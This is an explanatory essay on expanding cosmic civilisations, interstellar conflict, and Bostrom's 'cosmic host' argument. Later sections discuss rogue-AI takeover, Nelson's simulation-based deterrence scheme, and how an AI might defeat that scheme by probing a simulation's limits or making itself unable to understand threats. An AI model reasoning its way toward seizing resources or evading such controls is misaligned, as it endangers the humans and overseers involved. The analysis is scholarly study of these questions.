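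A civilisation might detect a neighbour's expansion before beginning its own. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much of the universe the later civilisation could still settle. He assumes that both civilisations expand at the same speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it, and that they neither fight nor share.

The observer sees the neighbour as it was when the light left. Suppose the neighbour appears to be just starting, at a distance of three billion light years. At nine tenths of the speed of light, its front has already crossed nine tenths of the gap by the time the light arrives, so it is only 300 million light years away. The two will meet about halfway across what remains. (These distances leave out the later stretching of space, as do those in the table.)

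The border is a surface that curves around the latecomer, leaving it free to expand on the far side. The table applies Olson's formulas to this example.

| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Volume left to the latecomer, in cubic billions of light years | Share of what it could have settled alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 290 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 1,352 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 913 | 6% |
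| 0.99 | 120 | 0.6% |

Faster travel helps the latecomer at speeds up to about three quarters of the speed of light. Above that, it helps the neighbour more, because the neighbour has already been expanding for nearly three billion years. Distance gives the latecomer little protection. Over a wide range of speeds, a neighbour at the greatest plausible distance leaves the latecomer less than twice as much volume as one just outside our own supercluster of galaxies.

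Two neighbours could cut off the latecomer in every direction, which Olson calls being trapped. If both appear three billion light years away, this happens at expansion speeds above 0.76 of the speed of light when they are at right angles in the sky, and above about 0.29 when they are in opposite directions.

These are best cases, because Olson assumes that the observer detects each neighbour at the very start and that no others are hidden. The fastest neighbours, to which a civilisation could lose the most, are also the hardest to spot in advance because their fronts arrive so soon after their light.

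Olson notes that a superintelligence built without enough care might start an expansion front even if its makers didn't want to expand, because more resources help with almost any goal. He suggests that these accidental fronts could be among the largest things visible in the universe.

### What a head start is worth

The latecomer in Olson's example loses so much because it is billions of years behind. A lead of a few centuries would hardly matter at such distances.

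Ignoring the expansion of space, suppose two civilisations start a billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light. If they leave at the same time, they meet in the middle after a billion years. If one leaves 1,000 years earlier, it has covered 500 light years by the time the other sets out. They then divide the remaining distance equally, so the border moves by 250 light years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a shift this small would seldom decide who got even one galaxy.

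Speed matters far more than a head start. If both civilisations leave together but one travels at 0.51 of the speed of light instead of 0.5, the border moves by about 5 million light years, as much as it would with a head start of nearly 20 million years. A civilisation that needed time to improve its engines could therefore wait up to about 19.6 million years, with its rival already on the way, and still gain more territory than if it had left at once at the lower speed.

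A short lead does matter between close neighbours. If two civilisations were 1,000 light years apart, a 1,000-year head start would let the leader take 750 of those light years, and a 2,000-year head start would let it reach the other's home before the other had left. How much a civilisation gains by hurrying therefore depends on how far away it thinks its rivals are. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, rivals are usually hundreds of millions of light years away.

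A civilisation with no rivals also has little reason to rush. The expansion of space carries galaxies out of its reach, but very slowly. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that if humanity expanded at half the speed of light, starting 100 years later would reduce the volume it could reach by about 0.0000019 percent. Humanity may not lose any galaxies by waiting that long, because they come in clusters with large gaps between them.

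### The cost of launching

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that the resources needed to reach other galaxies would not slow expanding civilisations down. A civilisation that had surrounded its star with energy collectors could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the star's output. Each probe would build more probes from the material it found on arrival.

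Six hours of the Sun's output, used with no waste, would accelerate about 600 billion tonnes to half the speed of light. By Hanson and colleagues' count, roughly five billion galaxies are within reach at that speed, so each could receive about 120 tonnes. The probes would have to use much of this mass as fuel to slow down, and real launchers would waste energy, but a civilisation could make up for these losses by running its launchers for a year instead of six hours.

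If launching takes so few resources, a civilisation doesn't have to choose between settling its own galaxy and claiming others. Its first launch could also be hard to reverse, because even a message at the speed of light would take a long time to overtake a probe that already had a lead. A probe travelling at 0.99 of the speed of light with a 1,000-year start would go 99,000 light years before the message caught up.

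### A race that burns what it is racing for

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson argues that if settlers compete at the frontier, selection would eventually determine how they behave. Settlers who move on quickly reach new places first, and their descendants make up most of the next wave. After many rounds, the settlers at the frontier are those whose habits make them expand fastest, whatever the civilisation originally wanted.

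Suppose settlements are ten million light years apart. Settlers who use few of the local resources for launching travel at half the speed of light, while those who use up nearly everything they find travel at 0.6 times the speed of light. The faster settlers gain more than three million years on each trip, so after ten trips they are 33 million years ahead. The slower settlers then find depleted galaxies wherever they go, so their restraint conserves no resources.

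Near the speed of light, going slightly faster takes much more energy. Going from 0.5 to 0.51 of the speed of light takes only 5 percent more energy per kilogram, but going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes three and a half times as much, and cuts the travel time over a billion light years by less than 1 percent. Sandberg's *Space Races* (2018) examines the resources needed to settle space at such speeds.

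If two civilisations both sped up from 0.5 to 0.99 of the speed of light, they would use about 39 times as much energy per kilogram, and the border between them would stay where it was. Each would still prefer to be the faster one, much as each country in Abraham and colleagues' model preferred to accelerate. The extra speed would let a civilisation reach more galaxies on its open sides before the expansion of space carries them away, but one surrounded by neighbours would not have that benefit.

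In Hanson's model the rivals can all come from the same planet, so even a civilisation that was alone could waste much of what it reached, because its own settlers would race one another. Its best chance to prevent this would be before the first launch, when everyone who might join the race was still close enough to agree on rules or build them into the probes. Hanson and colleagues expect coordination to be difficult once settlers are far apart, and give this as one reason the front might keep moving at a steady speed even if many settlers stopped.

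Hanson's model could also change how we interpret the example of the late starter with better engines. Waiting 19 million years to travel faster by 1 percent of the speed of light is worthwhile only if nobody else from home leaves in the meantime. Settlers who left early would have millions of years to take the nearest galaxies, including those the faster ships would later need for fuel.

### Is settled space bound to be violent?

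Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens after civilisations meet, which could be a fight over territory or a peaceful border. The philosopher Émile Torres expects conflict, and bases the argument in the blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) on Hobbes's claim that people without a government strong enough to restrain them will end up fighting. Torres argues that nobody could create such a government among the stars, so a species that settled space could not rule out a catastrophic war.

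Torres argues that humanity should put off settling space for as long as possible, for three reasons. First, isolated colonies would evolve into different species, or redesign themselves, and might no longer understand one another's feelings or motives. Second, the distances between them would be too great for shared institutions and would make communication unreliable. Third, the colonies could build weapons powerful enough to undermine deterrence, such as devices that focus a star's light on a target. One colony might even come to believe that it should end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer.

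The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argued that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because anyone able to move asteroids could also drop them on a planet. His concern begins within the solar system, where colonies on Mars or in the asteroid belt could attack Earth within months or years, long before anyone had to worry about borders between civilisations.

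*Thomas Hobbes in Space* points out that Torres's argument shows only that war is possible. It considers war between distant colonies less likely than Torres does, because they would not depend on the same resources and would seldom interact. It sees little reason for anyone to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. People who stay on a crowded Earth may have more to fight about. The post also warns that Torres's style of reasoning, in which a remote possibility of disaster justifies drastic precautions, might itself lead a nervous colony to attack first.

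This reply works best where colonies have plenty of empty space around them, but at a border between two expanding civilisations, both sides want the same galaxies. The reply also covers only attacks made for gain, and a neighbour might attack for safety, for the reasons Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis gave.

Torres's argument also has a gap, because the absence of a government doesn't by itself cause war. The rivals in Fearon's model have no government above them either, but they fight only if something prevents a deal, such as misjudgement or a promise that one side cannot trust. Torres needs to show that distance makes these problems worse. Distance probably does make misjudgement worse, since each side's information about the other would be very old. It is less clear that distance makes promises harder to trust. Civilisations that have developed for hundreds of millions of years may both have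 reached the limits of what physics allows, in which case neither would have to fear that the other would overtake it.

The character of the two civilisations would matter too. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes an exchange in which Simon Knutsson suggests that a species must learn to cooperate before it can colonise space, so one that does may be more peaceful than we are. Brian Tomasik answers that such a species could instead have suppressed its internal conflicts through authoritarian rule, or through a loyalty that doesn't extend to outsiders. Tomasik's answer seems right for a first meeting, because each civilisation would be an outsider to the other.

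### Attack and defence across light years

The outcome at a border depends largely on whether an attacker wants to take a galaxy or only to destroy what is in it. A defender has enormous advantages over an attacker who wants to take it. Olson expects self-replicating machines to fill a new galaxy in less time than they need to travel to the next one, so he expects thin borders, with hardly any galaxies shared between the two sides. An invader would have only what it brought, while the defender's industry would already fill the galaxy.

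The invader would also have old information. If it saw a weakly settled galaxy a million light years away and sent a fleet at half the speed of light, the fleet would find the galaxy three million years older than it had looked. Korhonen made the same point about neighbours 200 light years apart, and it is far stronger between galaxies. The rule that whoever arrives first keeps a galaxy could therefore hold without any treaty, because taking it later would not be worthwhile.

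Destroying a planet is easier, because it can't dodge and a fast weapon gives little warning. If an attacker fired a weapon at 99% of the speed of light from 1,000 light years away, it would arrive about ten years after the light from its launch. If the weapon travelled at half the speed of light, the target would have 1,000 years to prepare.

Destroying a planet or a star does not disarm a civilisation that has spread widely. An attacker that wiped out 1,000 galaxies belonging to a civilisation with a million would leave it with 99.9 percent of its territory. Survivors further away would see the first explosions before any weapon travelling behind that light could reach them. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to aim at everything from the start, including settlements it could not yet see.

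A civilisation that has not yet left its home star is far more exposed, because a single attack could end it. Spreading out would protect it, so a civilisation that fears unseen neighbours has a reason to launch early, even though doing so would gain it almost no territory. The launch might look threatening to a neighbour, which would soon lose its chance to destroy the civilisation. At intergalactic distances, though, the neighbour would learn of the launch far too late to stop it.

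Hanson and colleagues mention a speculative weapon that would overturn this comparison. A civilisation might trigger a decay of the vacuum, a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, and dispersing within its reach would not help. Nobody could gain territory from it either, so it would appeal only to a civilisation that wanted destruction for its own sake, such as Torres's colony that wants to end all suffering. It is not known whether physics permits such a weapon.

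A civilisation that only wants more galaxies seems to have little reason to fight at the border. Suppose an attacker had a 10 percent chance of capturing a settled galaxy and would use up resources worth a fifth of the galaxy's value in the attempt. On average it would lose a tenth of the galaxy's value, and it could have used the same resources to improve the territory it already held.

A peace at one point on the border might not extend to others. Two civilisations that met across a surface a billion light years wide would in effect be a very large number of local societies. News of an agreement could take a billion years to travel along the border, so each stretch would have to keep its own peace. A war would spread just as slowly, giving most of both civilisations ample time to decide whether to join it.

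## Would a newcomer that may not be first hold back?

A superintelligence with no equal on Earth might still be a newcomer in a universe with older and stronger powers. If it took everything it could reach, one of them might stop it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people who build a superintelligence should design it to respect what such powers would want.

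### Who might already be there?

Bostrom calls these powers the cosmic host, meaning the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. He thinks a host probably exists because one could arise in several ways. An infinite or immensely large universe would almost certainly contain civilisations far more advanced than ours. Some physical theories imply vast numbers of other universes. A god would also qualify, as would anyone running a computer simulation we live in. If nobody else is there, a superintelligence that people build could become the host.

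The case for simulators comes from an earlier paper, Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). It argues that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to run large numbers of detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none that could do so want to, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation ourselves.

*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation*, a religious response to Bostrom (2024), goes further and holds that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But some civilisation has to be first, and someone who thinks advanced life is extremely rare can consistently expect it to be ours.

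Some of these possible hosts would have far more power over a newcomer than others. A simulator could switch it off, while a civilisation beyond the range of any ship could never act on it directly. Bostrom concedes that the observable universe may well contain nobody else, but he thinks a distant power could still influence the newcomer indirectly, by predicting its behaviour and adjusting its own conduct in response. For example, an AI that wanted less suffering everywhere might restrain itself if it expected a distant civilisation to treat its own inhabitants better in return. This would require each to predict the other's behaviour without ever having observed it.

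### Prudence and morality

A newcomer has a prudential reason to respect the host's wishes, because the host may be able to help or harm it. Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons. The host's norms might be part of what morality consists of. The host might know more about morality than we do, as it presumably does about nearly everything else. Or a newcomer might owe others some consideration, like a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment who leaves the window open because the others want it that way, even though he is strong enough to close it.

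Bostrom's "good cosmic citizen" would keep some resources for its own purposes and help settle conflicts between older powers. It would not decide for itself how much its interests should count. It might prefer one vote per civilisation, but the established rule might give more votes to older civilisations or to those that control more energy.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum post from early 2026, questions whether such rules would deserve moral respect. The post distinguishes norms, which several parties uphold because they expect one another to comply, from domination, in which a much stronger party imposes its will with almost no effort or loss. If the host dominated everyone else, a newcomer would have less moral reason to obey but just as much self-interested reason. An AI without moral motives would respond only to the self-interested reason either way.

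### Deterring an AI that may be in a simulation

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation may do whatever it thinks the simulators would reward. Bostrom called this effect anthropic capture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a similar case that the philosopher Adam Elga considered in 2004, Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, which will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr Evil should surrender because he cannot tell whether he is the duplicate.

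In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using this kind of doubt to protect humanity. Suppose people will build either a friendly AI or a rogue one in 2040. The rogue AI would want to convert the Earth into computers to finish a long calculation. People publicly promise now that if the AI is friendly, they will later ask it to simulate the rogue AI they might have built. The simulated AI will have the same evidence as a real one. If it tries to destroy humanity, they will shut it down. If it spares humanity, they will let it finish its calculation.

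A real rogue AI that read this promise could not tell whether it was in 2040 or in the later simulation. In one of Nelson's examples, taking over is worth 1 to the AI and sparing people is worth 0.999, because people need only a tiny share of the resources. The AI should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is more than one in a thousand.

People could not simulate every rogue AI they might have built, but a sample might be enough. Suppose the friendly and rogue outcomes are equally likely, and people who get the friendly AI simulate one in every hundred possible rogue AIs. Each rogue AI would then have about a 1 percent chance of being simulated, ten times the chance needed to deter it.

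Nelson's proposal gives people a first-mover advantage, since they can make the promise before the AI exists. But the AI might try to take that advantage back by making itself unable to understand such threats. If the simulators foresaw this, they might see no point in making the threat, but if they would carry it out anyway, the change would not protect the AI. This resembles the race to commit that Kokotajlo described.

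The promise also has a commitment problem, because once people have a friendly AI, they are already safe and gain nothing by simulating a rogue one. Nelson tried to make the promise easy to keep by limiting the resources it would take to about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's future total. People might also lack the computing power for a convincing simulation, and a rogue AI could run demanding calculations to look for the simulation's limits. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to work but worth trying, given the stakes.

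A later version treats the arrangement as a trade in which the rogue AI spares people if it wins, and the friendly AI finishes the rogue AI's calculation if people win. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* adds that the simulation may have an unknown number of levels, so an AI that escaped from one test could never be sure it was not in another.

### What is restraint worth?

Suppose a newcomer that holds back gives up 1 percent of the resources it could attain. An older power, if one exists, would leave that newcomer alone but take everything from one that did not hold back. If p is the chance that such a power exists, the newcomer keeps 99 percent by holding back and can expect to keep a share of 1 − p by taking everything. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than 1 percent. Nelson's example has the same structure, but the newcomer gives up 0.1 percent.

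The threshold rises if restraint costs more or protects the newcomer less reliably.

| Cost of restraint | Chance that an older power takes everything from an unrestrained newcomer | Chance that it takes everything from a restrained one | Restraint pays if the chance of an older power is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 30% | 5% |

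Bostrom's argument depends on a series of assumptions, which *What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out in order. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable way and able to coordinate. They must have stable preferences about the universe as a whole, these preferences must give others reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 percent, far above the 1 percent threshold. It would fall to 1 percent only if each assumption had about a 40 percent chance. Moderate doubt about each assumption therefore does not defeat the prudential argument, provided the newcomer gives up little by holding back and knows what kind of restraint is wanted.

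### The older power may want the opposite

Nobody knows what an older power would want, and some might punish newcomers for holding back. Suppose that every older power takes everything either from newcomers that hold back or from those that don't. If these two kinds of older power are equally likely, a newcomer gains nothing by holding back, however likely it is that an older power exists. If the newcomer puts the chance of an older power at 10 percent, it should hold back only if it is at least 55 percent sure that such a power would punish taking rather than holding back.

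Bostrom gives an example of how badly a newcomer's makers could misjudge the host. The host might want people to align their AI with human values, since humans are fairly easy to satisfy. But if the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such failures usually produce the same goal, it might prefer that people fail to align theirs too. The host might also be divided, so that pleasing one member would anger another.

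Older powers may punish a newcomer for taking territory more often than for holding back, because a power that already holds territory would lose something if the newcomer took it but would seldom lose much if the newcomer left it alone. The forum post describes a hypothesis by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković that advanced civilisations might sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computation more efficient. Such a civilisation would look absent but might still defend its resources. Other powers might not care what happened elsewhere, and one that wanted useful trading partners might prefer a newcomer to grow.

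The same post proposes a few norms that many kinds of civilisation might share, including keeping accurate beliefs, reducing extreme suffering and preferring reversible choices. Preferring reversible choices seems the safest guide for a newcomer that doesn't know whom it might offend, because it can always take a galaxy later but may be unable to restore one it has consumed.

The post also reports experiments on whether language models would defer to a cosmic host. Models wrote 30 moral scenarios, many of them based on science fiction and fantasy. The available answers favoured human welfare, less suffering or the host's wishes. The tested models received instructions that assumed either a 10 or a 90 percent chance that a host exists. Gemini 3 Pro sided with the host more often under the 90 percent version. GPT-5.1 generally favoured reducing suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured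 human welfare. These results are preliminary and all three models have successors, but they suggest that training may affect an AI's willingness to defer more than the argument for deferring does.

### Very small probabilities and strong evidence

The less a newcomer gives up by holding back, or the worse the punishment for taking, the less likely an older power has to be for restraint to make sense. If the punishment were 100 times as bad as losing everything, giving up 1 percent would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 10,000. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands a small payment and threatens a harm so enormous that paying seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. Anyone who invented a terrible enough punishment could control an AI that reasoned this way. At such low probabilities, the AI would also have little basis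 for deciding whether a power that punished taking was more likely than one that punished restraint.

A newcomer might also find strong evidence that it is first. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent chance that an older power is within reach, and searches in a way that would reveal such a power 95 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent, which is below the threshold. Even if searching first delayed its expansion by a century, it would lose almost none of the volume it could reach.

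No search of this kind would rule out a simulator, or a power that could hide perfectly. A newcomer that planned to abandon restraint as soon as it felt safe might also fail to satisfy a power that could predict its plans. Bostrom recognises that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty that a later, better-informed civilisation may no longer have. He suggests that a moral power might therefore prefer newcomers to commit while they don't know their position.

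### Which goals make an AI cautious?

The 1 percent threshold assumes that an AI values every unit of resources equally. Human goals are easier to satisfy. As Bostrom notes, we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100. An AI that needed only one galaxy would lose nothing by leaving the rest alone, so even a small risk of punishment could restrain it.

The possibility of being in a simulation would do much less to restrain an AI that wanted as many resources as possible. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be in the real world or in a simulation with only a millionth of the resources. It would lose 1 percent of the real resources by holding back in the real world, and would protect a millionth of that total by holding back in the simulation. The possible loss is 10,000 times the possible gain, so it would take everything. The simulators could change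 its mind only by offering a large reward from their own world.

The simulators would have nothing to offer an AI with certain goals. For example, an AI that wanted real paperclips might consider simulated ones worthless, and would therefore act as if it were in the real world. Doubt about being in a simulation therefore restrains an AI with modest goals more than one that wants to use the whole Earth.

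### Hostile aliens as a reason to hurry

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé draws almost the opposite lesson from the possibility of older powers. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial superintelligence and will threaten us. It might destroy us out of fear, as in Liu's dark forest, or take our territory before we can expand. He therefore thinks developing AI faster is a wise precaution, since we may need AI to detect and resist an alien one. He also wants to sustain economic growth until humanity can settle the galaxy.

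In the game Naudé uses to support the first threat, a civilisation that discovers us loses nothing by striking, and no survivor or witness punishes it. Korhonen's objections to striking first apply here too. Naudé warns that people may be projecting human fears onto AI, and that superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another. He also repeats advice that humanity should not look like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which is hard to reconcile with growing quickly to become one.

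The possible dates of contact further weaken the case for haste. Naudé cites an estimate of about 500 million years until we meet an expanding civilisation. If a hostile one were certain to arrive within that time and equally likely to come in any century, its chance of arriving in a given century would be one in five million. Suppose that finishing AI a century sooner would save us from an arrival in that century but raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The added risk would be 50,000 times the risk removed. The two risks would be equal only if the aliens were certain to arrive within about 10,000 years.

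Bostrom also thinks an older power might favour an early superintelligence, but mainly because a long delay could become permanent. In his example, a developer with a year's lead pauses for six months to check its safety measures, and the pause is likely to end as competitors catch up. If governments instead impose a six-month worldwide moratorium, the institutions that enforce it may grow stronger and extend it. He thinks the host might accept a delay that improved safety without making superintelligence much less likely. Like the rest of his case, this depends on guesses about what the host wants.

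### Hostile aliens as a reason to cooperate

In an argument posted on an online forum in 2026, the same threat is a reason for people and AI to cooperate. The argument depends on the assumptions that faster technological progress now improves the odds of surviving hostile aliens, that biological and artificial minds have complementary strengths, and that betraying a partner does lasting damage to trust. Many civilisations might build similar AIs, but each civilisation would have its own evolutionary history. An AI that kept people as allies might therefore fight in ways that an alien AI could not predict. People and the AI would also have a long record of living together without destroying each other, which no newly met alien could quickly match.

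The forum argument's premises do not support its conclusion that cooperation is the dominant strategy over the long term, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. An AI would have to compare the resources needed to keep people with the protection they provided. If keeping them took 0.01 percent of its resources and it saw a 10 percent chance of a hostile encounter, they would have to raise its chance of surviving one by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worth keeping. That is a small contribution, but a superintelligence might get the same unpredictability from a random-number generator or by studying a few captive people. The argument also does not apply to an AI that gives no weight to its own survival.
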